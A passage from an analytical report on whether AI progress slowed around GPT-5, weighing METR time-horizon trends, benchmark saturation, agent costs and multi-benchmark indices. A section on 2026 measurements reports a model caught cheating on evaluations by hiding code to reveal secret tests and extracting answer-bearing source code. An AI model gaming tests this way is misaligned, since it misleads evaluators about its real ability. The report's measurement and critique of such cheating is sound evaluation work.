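horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

They prove that a product of staggered S-curves keeps growing quickly until the last one passes its inflection point. In their fit, base models passed that point in November 2024, and reasoning was projected to pass its own in June 2026. On this view, the steady exponential depended on a new technology arriving just as gains from the old one slowed, and there is no guarantee that another will arrive. This is close to Newport's argument about pre-training, except that the slowdown comes later.

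METR replies on its results page that it has seen no sign of slowing, and that when only the left side of an S-curve is visible, small changes in the data can produce very different estimates of the ceiling. The result for the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, was better evidence than either side's statistics. METR put its time horizon at about 12 hours, and even the lowest of METR's alternative estimates was just over five hours, above the simple sigmoid's ceiling. Scott Alexander's essay *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* ranks the sigmoid forecast first in a "Sigmoid Misidentification Hall Of Fame". Alexander agrees that every exponential levels off eventually, but says this doesn't tell us when.

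The two-technology model is harder to dismiss because its forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and only then flattens. Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon was far above that forecast as well (a seven-month doubling from Claude 3.7 Sonnet gives a little over three hours for February 2026), but a high result before July doesn't rule out a later plateau. By July, METR's tasks could no longer measure the most capable models well enough to check whether a plateau had begun.

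### Clean tasks and targeted training

METR's self-contained, automatically scored tasks are tidier than most work, and they don't involve other people. In the original paper, Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether a mistake is irreversible or whether success is hard to measure. Models did worse on the messier tasks but improved on them about as fast as on the tidier ones. Kwa and colleagues could not test whether this holds for much messier work, because their suite contains none. METR has also found that agents succeed substantially less often when people judge the whole result, not just whether it passes a test.

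The December 2025 forum post *How to game the METR plot* makes a more serious objection. In 2025 the frontier time horizon rose from about one hour to four, and TH1 had only 14 tasks in that range. HCAST's task descriptions are public, and many of those in this range are cybersecurity contests or machine-learning engineering. A company that trained on similar problems could pass one or two more of the 14 and raise its horizon noticeably. The post doesn't accuse anyone of doing this on purpose. AI companies want their models to be good at programming anyway, so the horizon rises fastest on the skills they are working hardest to improve.

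A few tasks can strongly affect a model's measured time horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on about 60% of the tasks that take people one to two hours, yet its horizon was 59 minutes because it failed all of the tasks that take two to four hours. There were only six of these, mostly security contests. The post suggests that Anthropic may have been cautious about training models for hacking.

The post also suggests that METR's choice of a logistic curve produces the exponential trend almost automatically. A METR employee replied in the comments that a cruder curve gave the same trend. According to the employee, this happens because the tasks are spread roughly evenly over the logarithm of their length and models' overall scores rise at a roughly constant rate, so each added point lengthens the horizon by a similar factor.

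Another commenter thought this arithmetic made progress look more impressive than it was. By the commenter's figures, o3 passed 66% of the tasks, GPT-5 70% and Claude Opus 4.5 75%, a much smaller rise than a tripling. Still, those scores don't show a slowdown. The top score rose four percentage points in the four months from o3 to GPT-5, and five in the next three and a half months.

METR has no full answer to the point about training. Kwa, who disagreed with parts of the post, put the limited number and range of tasks near the top of his list of concerns. In a later note, he conceded that companies can use reinforcement learning to train on anything a program can grade, which makes it hard to write gradable tasks that don't overstate real-world ability. METR recalculated horizons using only its private tasks, about 85% of the suite. Most models' horizons changed by 5–10%, but Claude Opus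 4.6's fell from 12 hours to about seven, almost entirely because it had done so well on the public RE-Bench tasks. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks. But the recalculation can only detect training on the published tasks themselves, because practice on similar problems would raise both private and public scores.

This objection bears most directly on the 2025 dispute. Companies expanded reinforcement learning while METR's doubling time was shortening. That fits the METR researcher's guess that the fast pace applied only to tasks a program can score. No reanalysis of METR's data can settle whether the guess is right, because that would require evidence about tasks outside the suite.

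### Are longer horizons bought with computing power?

In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that if each new model reaches its record only by using more computing power per task, the trend is like Formula 1, showing what is possible at any price and not what is practical. He estimates that the number of tokens models generate per task has grown about 100,000-fold in seven years.

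METR's total spending doesn't show how the hourly cost of AI work is changing, because METR tests the best a model can do by letting agents run until more computation stops helping, and often well beyond that point. Ord used a chart from METR's GPT-5 evaluation that shows the horizon each model reaches at different budgets, and divided the budget by the horizon to get a cost per hour of human work. At their most economical, the models cost between 40 cents and $40 an hour, compared with $120 for a human engineer. Near their limits they cost far more. GPT-5's cost rose from about $13 an hour at a 45-minute horizon to $120 at two hours, and o3's reached $350 at an hour and a half. Since models with longer horizons tended to cost more per hour, Ord found "moderate evidence" that hourly costs were rising exponentially.

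If so, horizons at a fixed hourly price would grow more slowly than METR's. But the evidence is thin. Ord notes that METR estimated the prices of OpenAI's reasoning models from o1's, so the estimates may be several times too high. Those models are the ones that make the rise in hourly cost look steep. In his own figures, Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 2024 and Grok 4 from July 2025 both cost 40 cents an hour at their most economical, though Grok 4's horizon is several times longer.

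Dividing the budget by the time horizon also overstates the cost near a model's limit. To raise a two-hour horizon, an agent has to succeed on some tasks that take people four or eight hours. The budget must be large enough for those tasks, but the calculation divides it by only two hours. Longer tasks use more tokens, just as they take people more hours, so a rising cost per task doesn't show that AI is getting more expensive relative to people.

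Epoch AI argued in reply to Ord that the price of reaching any given level of capability falls rapidly, which would make the expense of a new record temporary. This argument doesn't directly show how much of the trend's slope came from extra spending, but Ord's data don't show that the share was large.

### Why the measurements broke down in 2026

To locate a model's 50% point, METR needs plenty of tasks that the model fails. TH1.1 has no tasks longer than 30 hours and few that the strongest models cannot do. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December 2025 to February 2026, already called the suite "nearly saturated". In May 2026, METR warned about measurements above 16 hours because the suite has no tasks even twice that long, which leaves almost no data to constrain the upper half of the curve.

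Failures on easy tasks can then lengthen a model's estimated horizon, even though they worsen its record. When METR changed Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. Occasional failures on trivial tasks flatten the fitted logistic curve, and a flatter curve crosses 50% at a longer task length. The same change made no substantial difference for weaker models, which have tasks on both sides of their horizon.

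Cheating made the problem much worse. In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and caught it cheating more often than any public model it had tested with its standard scaffold. In one task, the model hid code in its trial submissions to reveal the secret tests. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
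|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | more than 270 hours | not given |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, a gap of more than four and a half doublings. At one doubling every 131 days, the choice of scoring rule makes a difference equal to about 20 months of progress. The standard rule may be too harsh, since a model that cheats on a task might have been able to do it honestly. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. If models cheat more as they improve, either choice can distort the trend's slope, and so can any cheating that METR fails to catch.

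METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It used the long-term trend and other benchmark scores shared by OpenAI to judge that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models.

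## Did GPT-5 fall on the time-horizon trend?

METR tested GPT-5 before its release, so its estimate was available from the start of the debate. METR estimated the model's 50% time horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes (95% confidence interval of 1 to 4.5 hours) and its 80% horizon at 25 minutes (8 to 65 minutes). The previous record at 50% was Grok 4's 1 hour 50 minutes. At 80%, o3 and Claude Opus 4 shared the previous record of 20 minutes, while Grok 4's horizon was 15 minutes.

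Transformer quoted Barnes as saying that "capability improvement trends are rapid, and GPT-5 is somewhat above-trend," but also reported that the new record was below some people's expectations. Both statements were reasonable because people were extending different trend lines.

### The step from o3 to GPT-5

The simplest check compares GPT-5 with o3. For any two models,

doubling time = days between releases × ln 2 / ln(new horizon / old horizon)

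OpenAI released o3 on 16 April 2025 and GPT-5 on 7 August, 113 days later. METR's figures for the two models have changed since, so the answer depends on which version goes into the formula:

| Version of the figures | o3 | GPT-5 | Growth | Doublings | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TH1, as published by August 2025 | 92 min | 137 min | 1.49× | 0.57 | 197 days |
| TH1, as listed in January 2026 | 94 min | 138 min | 1.47× | 0.55 | 204 days |
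| TH1.1, January 2026 | 121 min | 214 min | 1.77× | 0.82 | 137 days |

On the original tasks, OpenAI's progress over those four months was close to the seven-month doubling that METR had measured since 2019. On the revised tasks, the doubling time between the same two models was four and a half months. Someone doing this calculation in August 2025 would therefore have found that the long trend was continuing, but by February 2026 they would have found a clear acceleration.

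The confidence intervals allow either reading. On TH1, METR gives o3 a range of 48 to 165 minutes and GPT-5 a range of 68 to 281, so each model's range includes the other's central estimate. The two models are easier to rank than this overlap suggests, because much of the error comes from the choice of tasks and affects both models in the same direction. For example, when METR removed seven tasks it considered faulty in its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a later OpenAI model, that model's horizon and GPT-5's both rose by about 28%.

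But even allowing for shared error, the calculation is too imprecise to distinguish a doubling time of four months from one of seven. If the errors in the two logarithms have a correlation of 0.9, which is generous, the 95% range for the doubling time is 113 days to almost three years on TH1, and 86 to 335 days on TH1.1.

The TH1.1 figures in the table predate METR's March 2026 correction of a fitting mistake, which adds a little more doubt. The correction probably changed the estimates for o3 and GPT-5 by similar amounts, because the two models are close in ability. In the extreme case, if it cut GPT-5's estimate by 20% (the largest cut) and left o3's unchanged, the doubling time on the revised tasks would be 226 days, slower than the old trend.

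Choosing a different earlier model changes the estimated doubling time even more. Grok 4 came out 29 days before GPT-5, and the increase from its 110-minute time horizon to GPT-5's 137 minutes implies a doubling time of 92 days. This calculation uses the same formula and published data as the 197-day figure, though it isn't a serious estimate of the pace of progress.

### Which trend line?

In August 2025, people could extend either METR's trend since 2019, with time horizons doubling every seven months, or the trend since 2024, with doubling every four months but much less data. The table shows the time horizon each trend would predict for GPT-5's release date, starting from either of two earlier models.

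| Starting point | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (54 min, February 2025) | 92 min | 137 min |
| o3 (92 min, April 2025) | 133 min | 175 min |

GPT-5's time horizon was 137 minutes. If the trend lines start from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-5 was exactly on the fast line and about four months ahead of the slow one. If they start from o3, it was barely above the slow line and well below the fast one. The results differ because o3 had itself jumped ahead of both lines from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. GPT-5 therefore looks like continued fast progress if that jump was part of the trend, or a return to the old pace if it was a one-off.

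Barnes's "somewhat above-trend" makes sense against the seven-month line. Shortly before the release, Greenblatt had extended the four-month line from o3, which gave about three hours, and lowered this to a median forecast of 2 hours 45 minutes. He wrote that a horizon above six hours, or two doublings from o3, would show that progress in 2025 was fast and perhaps very fast, and that a result below the trend would be strong evidence against expecting such speed. He also warned that a shortfall would be hard to recognise, because two hours and three hours are difficult to tell apart.

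Wildeford had forecast 2 hours 54 minutes, with a 90% interval from 1.4 to 4.4 hours, and called the result "very on-trend". Landing inside that interval was an easy test, because its lower end, 84 minutes, is below the score of GPT-5's predecessor, o3. Both forecasters' central estimates were too high, by 20% and 27%, which amounts to a delay of about a month to six weeks if the time horizon doubles every four months.

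Wildeford concluded more firmly that progress had not become extraordinarily fast. When OpenAI demonstrated o3 in December 2024, some people thought reinforcement learning might now improve models at that speed. Wildeford argued that GPT-5 would then have been a much larger advance than it was. METR's data support this despite their wide intervals, because the upper end of GPT-5's interval was only four and a half hours.

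The most demanding comparison was with *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI systems automate AI research within about two years. *AI 2027* projected that 80% time horizons would grow faster than exponentially, with each doubling taking less time than the one before, and reach four hours by the end of 2025. A forum commenter called GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes strong evidence against this curve. To reach four hours on schedule, the best models would have needed more than three doublings in under five months, or one about every six weeks.

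One of the scenario's authors replied that the graph showed a simplified version of their model, and that GPT-5 did not strongly contradict the full version. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) later compared progress over the whole of 2025 with both versions, adjusting for METR's new tasks. The 80% horizon had moved at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the original model, but only 0.66 times the pace of the published curve, which had contained an error. The commenter was therefore right about the published graph, but the reply was also right that some faster-than-exponential curves still fitted the data, because such curves can look almost exponential in their early years.

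The January 2026 revision changed the trend lines as well as GPT-5's estimated horizon. On TH1.1, horizons since 2024 doubled every 89 days, and an early-2026 essay, *METR Time Horizons*, put the new pace at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. Extending an 89-day doubling from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's revised 60 minutes gives about 215 minutes for GPT-5's release date, and METR measured 214. Extending it from o3's 121 minutes gives about 290. GPT-5 is therefore on the recent trend from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and below the trend from o3, almost as it was in August 2025. Its position improved only relative to the seven-month trend. The 89-day figure also includes GPT-5 and later models, so it isn't an independent forecast.

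### The evidence for a slowdown

The sceptics' best evidence was GPT-5's small gain in reliability. Its 50% horizon was 49% longer than o3's, but its 80% horizon was only 25% longer, up from 20 minutes to 25. At that rate, the 80% horizon would take almost a year to double. A company that wants to hand over work without checking every result has more use for an 80% horizon than a 50% one, so people had good reason to be less impressed by the model than by its record 50% horizon.

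Five minutes is a small difference, though, when the interval for GPT-5 runs from 8 minutes to 65. METR's method also tends to understate 80% horizons, because the occasional failures on trivial tasks that flatten the fitted curve move its 80% point towards shorter tasks. When METR removed those failures from Claude Opus 4.6's results, the model's 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours. The fitting mistake lowered 80% horizons too.

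These errors would explain GPT-5's small gain only if they affected GPT-5 more than o3. Results on the revised tasks show little sign of that. On TH1.1, the 80% horizon rose from 24 minutes for o3 to 32 minutes for GPT-5, which still implies a doubling time of about nine months.

Greenblatt based his case for slower progress on how companies had achieved the gains. He had thought it plausible that they would rapidly scale up reinforcement learning on programming tasks and reach horizons of about eight hours by the summer of 2025. Companies did scale it up, and several trained models with far more compute than GPT-4, but no very large jump followed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 had already disappointed him because their performance suggested that more reinforcement learning would not easily produce much better programming agents. He also thought that reinforcement learning on the same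 pre-trained model might bring diminishing returns.

Greenblatt estimated that time horizons had doubled about every 210 days historically, every 185 days in 2024 and every 135 days in 2025. He expected a doubling time of about 170 days for the next two years, which would be slower than the pace in early 2025 but faster than the long-run average. Because progress in 2025 was on or somewhat above the trend, he thought it less likely that AI had started to level off soon after GPT-4.

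A reader on Redwood Research's blog asked whether Greenblatt was reading too much into one release, since OpenAI might have wanted a cheap model that matched its competitors more than an impressive one. Greenblatt replied that he had changed his view mostly because of the year as a whole, and that GPT-5 had only prompted him to write about it. His argument is therefore stronger than the many reactions that judged the whole field by a single launch.

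### What the November 2025 models added

The first new evidence weakly favoured the sceptics. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September, had a time horizon of 1 hour 53 minutes, shorter than GPT-5's. A forum commenter who had predicted that growth would soon flatten into an S-curve took this as support, while admitting that it was one data point. The evidence was weak because the frontier did not move and Sonnet is not Anthropic's largest line of models.

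OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max raised the frontier on 19 November, but only to 2 hours 42 minutes (interval 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes). Its 80% horizon was about 30 minutes, compared with 26 minutes for GPT-5 in the same report. METR called this "an on-trend improvement". The result fell between the predictions of the seven-month and four-month lines, and within the 95% confidence intervals of both.

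The same number looks much worse in other comparisons. A rise from 137 minutes to 162 in 104 days implies a doubling time of about 14 months. A seven-month doubling time starting from o3 would have given 186 minutes by that date, so the new record was below even the slower trend when measured from o3. METR's scoring rules explain part of this, since the horizon would have been 3 hours 50 minutes if METR had counted attempts that involved cheating as successes. But METR's testers also thought the model was only mildly better than GPT-5, and it was later about 10% ahead on the revised tasks. For a month, then, the public record fitted a slowdown since April reasonably well.

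That month ended on 19 December, when METR added Claude Opus 4.5 to its chart. Anthropic had released the model on 24 November, five days after GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR first estimated its time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from under two hours to more than 20. The central estimate was more than twice GPT-5's and above the ceiling of the simple S-curve that Ge and colleagues later fitted without Opus 4.5. But the interval extended below that ceiling, so the Opus 4.5 result alone could not refute the curve.

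Opus 4.5 also makes it possible to measure over a longer period, which turns out to matter more than the choice of tasks:

| Period | Days | Doubling time, TH1 | Doubling time, TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 to GPT-5 | 113 | 204 days | 137 days |
| GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.5 | 109 | 102 days | 188 days |
| o3 to Claude Opus 4.5 | 222 | 137 days | 158 days |

On the original tasks, progress was slow before GPT-5 and then very fast, whereas on the revised tasks it was fast before GPT-5 and then slowed. The difference comes mainly from GPT-5 itself, because the revision raised its horizon much more than those of o3 and Opus 4.5. Across the whole period, the doubling times from the two suites differ by only three weeks.

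Both doubling times fall between four and seven months, so from April to November 2025 the frontier improved faster than its average since 2019 but somewhat more slowly than the four-month pace METR had found for 2024 and early 2025. The March 2026 correction would lengthen the 158 days a little. Even if it lowered Opus 4.5's time horizon by the full 20% and left o3's unchanged, the doubling time would be 205 days, still no slower than the old trend. The uncertainty in the models' scores remains large, but a stall would have required the central estimates to be wrong by a factor of about three in the direction that exaggerates progress.

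Greenblatt's forecast was close at first on the revised tasks. A 170-day doubling time, starting from GPT-5's 214 minutes, predicts 334 minutes for Opus 4.5, and METR measured 320. It predicts about seven and a half hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, but METR's estimate was about 12 hours.

The evidence on reliability stayed more favourable to the sceptics through the end of 2025. On TH1, Opus 4.5's 80% horizon was 27 minutes, the same as GPT-5's, although its 50% horizon was twice as long. On TH1.1, Opus 4.5's 80% horizon was 42 minutes, compared with 32 for GPT-5. Both figures for Opus 4.5 were far below the four hours on the *AI 2027* graph. The 80% horizon then rose quickly, to 1 hour 10 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6 and just over three hours for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, though some of that increase came from METR's correction to its fitting method.

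## Was GPT-5 a smaller step over GPT-4 than GPT-4 was over GPT-3?

Alex Wilkins wrote in New Scientist that on many benchmarks GPT-5 had gained less over GPT-4 than GPT-4 had gained over GPT-3. His report on the launch ran under the headline "GPT-5's modest gains suggest AI progress is slowing down". When Obsolete asked him for examples, Wilkins replied that models released years apart are hard to compare, and named two tests, MMLU and HumanEval. The computer scientist David Bader made a similar comparison on launch day, saying in *Slaughterhouse GPT-5* (2025), an article for the news outlet Puck, that improvements were "not as dramatic as those first couple of releases".

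MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced it and reported that the largest GPT-3 model scored almost 20 percentage points above random guessing, which gets 25%. HumanEval is the programming test on which GPT-3 solved none of the problems. The table also includes scores from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT.

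| Test | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 44% | 70.0% | 86.4% | a few points above GPT-4 |
| HumanEval | 0% | 48.1% | 67.0% | 93.4% |

GPT-4 gained 42 points over GPT-3 on MMLU and 67 on HumanEval. GPT-5 gained about 7 and 26 points over GPT-4, using o3's 93% on MMLU as a reasonable stand-in for GPT-5's score. These numbers were publicly available in August 2025, and Wilkins's arithmetic was right.

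### Two tests with little room left

GPT-5 would have had to score 129% on MMLU and 134% on HumanEval to match GPT-4's gains over GPT-3, so neither test could have recorded a second jump of that size.

Comparing failure rates instead of success rates partly corrects for saturation, and the two tests then give different results. On HumanEval, GPT-4 failed a third as many problems as GPT-3, and GPT-5 failed a fifth as many as GPT-4, so GPT-5 made the larger step. On MMLU, GPT-4 cut the share of wrong answers by a factor of four, from 56% to about 14%, while o3 only halved GPT-4's share. Saturation therefore doesn't fully explain the smaller second step on MMLU.

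But MMLU had stopped registering a lot of progress well before GPT-5. *ChatGLM* (2024), a paper on a Chinese family of language models, lists scores for three versions of GPT-4:

| Version of GPT-4 | MMLU | HumanEval | MATH (competition problems) | GPQA (science questions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 86.4% | 67.0% | 52.9% | 35.7% |
| November 2023 | 84.7% | 83.7% | 64.3% | 42.5% |
| April 2024 | 86.7% | 88.2% | 73.4% | 49.3% |

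GPT-4 gained 20 points on competition mathematics and 14 on science questions in thirteen months, but its MMLU score barely changed. Claude 3 Opus and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, both from early 2024, also scored within a point of the original GPT-4 on MMLU.

A sceptic could argue that MMLU mostly tests breadth of knowledge, and that models' knowledge did grow more slowly once companies turned to reasoning and programming. The scores fit that explanation too, because GPT-4's 86% was not a hard ceiling and o3 later exceeded it. MMLU is therefore some evidence that one kind of ability improved more slowly after GPT-4, but it doesn't support a conclusion about AI progress in general.

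The gain from GPT-3 to GPT-4 also came in more than one step. GPT-3.5 accounted for 26 of the 42 points gained on MMLU and 48 of the 67 gained on HumanEval. The HumanEval score rose 19 points from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, less than the 26-point rise from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

### Epoch AI's comparison

After GPT-5's launch, Epoch AI compared the two generational steps using a different set of tests for each, because models had by then nearly maxed out most of the benchmarks on which GPT-3 could score anything. Epoch was trying to capture the progress people had perceived, so for each period it picked benchmarks that AI researchers often cited at the time, particularly ones on which the older model struggled. On these tests, both GPT-4 and GPT-5 improved dramatically on the previous generation.

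The two steps can look similar in size when measured with MMLU and GPQA. Both are multiple-choice exams with four options per question, but GPQA's questions are much harder.

| Exam | Older model | Newer model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | GPT-3, 44% | GPT-4, 86% | 42 points |
| GPQA | GPT-4, 36% | GPT-5, 86% | 50 points |

The GPQA row takes GPT-4's score from the *ChatGLM* paper and GPT-5's from Epoch AI's measurements, so the gain could be off by a few points. Claude 3 Opus, for example, gets 50% in the paper and 47% in Epoch's data. An error of that size wouldn't change the comparison much.

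Epoch called its approach naive and acknowledged its weaknesses. The choice of benchmarks was subjective. Epoch also compared raw percentage points, although going from 90% to 95% is arguably harder and more significant than going from 50% to 55%. And it couldn't get results for the original March 2023 version of GPT-4 on three tests. It used a June 2023 version for GPQA Diamond (the subset of GPQA that Epoch uses) and the hardest MATH problems, and GPT-4 Turbo from April 2024, a more substantial update, for a mock version of the AIME mathematics competition. These substitutions probably make GPT-5's gains look smaller than they were.

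The bigger problem with comparing the two steps is the rule for choosing tests. The older model must score poorly on a test for it to be included, so there is always plenty of room to improve, and any decent successor will post a big gain. Epoch's comparison is good evidence against the claim that GPT-5 barely improved on GPT-4, but it can't show which step was larger.

Obsolete's counterexamples have the same flaw as MMLU and HumanEval, except that they miss progress at the bottom of the scale rather than the top. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-4 Turbo solved 2.8% of the problems in late 2023 and GPT-5 solved 65% (OpenAI's own figure was higher). That is a huge gain, but GPT-4 Turbo's score is too close to zero for the test to measure how much GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.

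### The two steps in time horizons

METR's time horizon covers all three models on one scale, so it comes closest to a fair comparison. Epoch AI calculated that the horizon grew by a factor of 36 from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and 25 from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Obsolete used a rounder figure for GPT-4 and got factors of about 33 and 27, which it took to suggest "a relative slowdown".

GPT-5 had less time, though. GPT-4 came out 34 months after GPT-3, and GPT-5 came out 29 months after GPT-4. A factor of 36 is log₂ 36 = 5.2 doublings, and a factor of 25 is 4.6 doublings, so the doubling times are

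34 / 5.2 ≈ 6.6 months for GPT-3 to GPT-4

29 / 4.6 ≈ 6.2 months for GPT-4 to GPT-5

The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was smaller than the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but the pace was the same or very slightly faster. At the earlier pace, the 29 months between GPT-4 and GPT-5 would have brought about a 21-fold increase, and the actual increase was 25-fold. Obsolete's own numbers give doubling times of 6.7 months for the first step and 6.1 months for the second, so they don't support the slowdown it suggested. The data behind these calculations was all public in August 2025.

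The difference between doubling times of 6.6 and 6.2 months is far too small to call an acceleration. GPT-4 is the end of one step and the start of the other, so any error in its horizon enlarges one step and shrinks the other. With GPT-3 at nine seconds and GPT-5 at 137 minutes, the two doubling times would be equal if GPT-4's horizon were just under six minutes. METR estimated it at 5.4 minutes, with a range from 2.5 to 10.3. If it was 2.5 minutes, progress sped up, with the doubling time falling from 8.4 months before GPT-4 to 5.0 months after it. If it was 10.3 minutes, progress slowed, with the doubling time rising from 5.6 months to 7.8.

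GPT-3's figure is also uncertain. OpenAI had withdrawn the original model, so Kwa and colleagues tested davinci-002, a substitute that the company advertised as equivalent. Davinci-002 failed every task that takes people more than a minute, so its nine-second figure depends entirely on its results on the very short, single-step tasks.

The revised estimates in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) moved the result in GPT-5's favour, because GPT-4's horizon went down and GPT-5's went up:

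| Estimates | GPT-3 to GPT-4 | Doubling time | GPT-4 to GPT-5 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TH1, public in August 2025 | 36× | 6.6 months | 25× | 6.2 months |
| TH1.1, January 2026 | 23× | 7.5 months | 61× | 4.9 months |

On these figures, GPT-5 was the larger step even without adjusting for time. The first factor in the second row mixes two sets of tasks because METR didn't retest GPT-3, but this probably matters little. GPT-3 had failed all the longer tasks, and new ones would only have added to its failures. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains a fitting mistake, but correcting it wouldn't reverse the order. Even if the correction took the full 20% off GPT-5's horizon and left GPT-4's unchanged, the second factor would still be 49.

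The time-horizon data don't support New Scientist's reading. The data available in August 2025 suggested that the trend had continued from one generation to the next, and the later data lean towards acceleration.

GPT-5 also kept up this pace without the hundredfold increase in training compute that came with earlier generations. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that GPT-5 needed less than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released months earlier.

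### What people compared GPT-5 with

Hardly anyone in August 2025 had been using the GPT-4 of March 2023 the week before. They had been using o3, Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro or Grok 4. Scores on GPQA Diamond from Epoch AI show how much of the distance earlier releases had already covered:

| Model | Released | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | July 2023 | 35% |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 47% |
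| GPT-4o (August version) | August 2024 | 49% |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 60% |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 87% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 86% |

GPT-5 scored about 50 points higher than GPT-4 but one point lower than a rival released four weeks earlier. Programming results look similar. Weights & Biases' *GPT-5 Benchmark Scores*, a summary of launch results, lists GPT-4o at 30.8% on SWE-bench Verified, o3 at 69.1% and GPT-5 at 74.9%. o3 had already achieved 38 points of the 44-point gain from GPT-4o to GPT-5.

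Far fewer capable models were available when GPT-4 launched than when GPT-5 did. METR estimates GPT-3.5's time horizon at 36 seconds, and people who switched from it to GPT-4 got a model with a horizon nine times as long. For people who switched to GPT-5, the horizon was one and a half times as long as o3's and one and a quarter times as long as Grok 4's. This is enough to explain most of the difference in how the two launches felt, even if the underlying pace of progress did not change.

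OpenAI's early release schedule sharpened the contrast between the two steps. Obsolete points out that ChatGPT launched in late 2022 on technology that was already nearly a year old, so when GPT-4 followed a few months later, the public saw a backlog of progress all at once. After that, competition pushed companies to release models almost as soon as they had trained them. Between September 2024 and June 2025, the top score on Epoch AI's index of many benchmarks changed hands five times. In December 2025, Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* said that more frequent releases explained the disappointment with GPT-5 better than a slowdown did.

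Frequent releases can explain the small step from o3 to GPT-5 whether AI progress was fast or slow. The disappointment with GPT-5 therefore isn't evidence of a slowdown, but the frequent releases can't show that progress continued. Showing that requires measurements over the whole period, such as the time horizons.

Even if progress hadn't slowed, GPT-5 might have seemed a smaller step because earlier models could already follow instructions. The original GPT-3 barely could, and the models that learned to do so made ChatGPT possible. Obsolete argues that crossing a threshold like that opens up more new uses than later gains can, because fewer unexplored uses remain. If so, a 25-fold gain that starts from a useful assistant will impress people less than a 36-fold gain that starts from a text generator. Sceptics could fairly say that such thresholds are what matter and that GPT-5 didn't cross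 one, though o1 and o3 arguably had, and Wildeford counted both among the releases that shocked the world after GPT-4.

Wildeford found that experts who had tried the best models of the summer were mostly unexcited by GPT-5. He thought ordinary users would gain more, because by his estimate about 98% of them used ChatGPT for free, and they were getting a stronger, faster model without having to choose between confusingly named versions.

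## What did indices that combine many benchmarks show?

METR's time horizon covers mostly software tasks, so it can't show whether progress was similar across other skills. Many benchmarks cover those skills, but Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* reports that they tend to saturate within one to three years. Combining many benchmarks into one index avoids this problem but requires some assumptions.

### The index available in August 2025

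Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, was already publishing its Intelligence Index when GPT-5 came out. The index averages a model's scores on tests in areas such as science, mathematics and programming. Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology*, which covers newer indexes for single professions, explains that the company runs every component test itself before combining the scores. This prevents developers from improving their position by publishing only their best results.

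Nathan Lambert reported in Interconnects that GPT-5 took first place on this index. It also came first in every category on LMArena, where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. Lambert still saw the model as a solid step along the existing trend and "nothing like a step change". Gemini 2.5 Pro, the previous model to lead nearly every LMArena category, had made the biggest jump there since GPT-4 Turbo.

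In August 2025, a reader could conclude from these rankings that GPT-5 had advanced the frontier on broad measures, but not dramatically. The rankings were little help in judging the speed of progress, though, because a model ranks first whether its lead is small or large.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index joins benchmarks

Epoch AI's index, the ECI, places models and benchmarks on one scale. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a paper by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, and its core is one equation:

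score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which controls how quickly scores rise as ability increases. METR uses the same logistic function, σ, for its time horizons. When C equals D, the model should score 50%.

Overlapping results tie everything together. Take two invented tests, both with a slope of 0.1, and three models, of which only one has taken both tests:

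| | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 50% | not tested |
| Middle model | 88% | 12% |
| New model | not tested | 50% |

The old model's ability equals the difficulty of the easy test. The middle model scored 88% on that test, and σ(2) is 0.88, so its ability is 2 / 0.1 = 20 points higher. Its 12% on the hard test puts it 20 points below that test's difficulty, which equals the new model's ability. The new model is therefore 40 points above the old one, although the two never took the same test. The equation also predicts the scores missing from the table, which are 98% for the new model on the easy test and 2% for the old model on the hard test.

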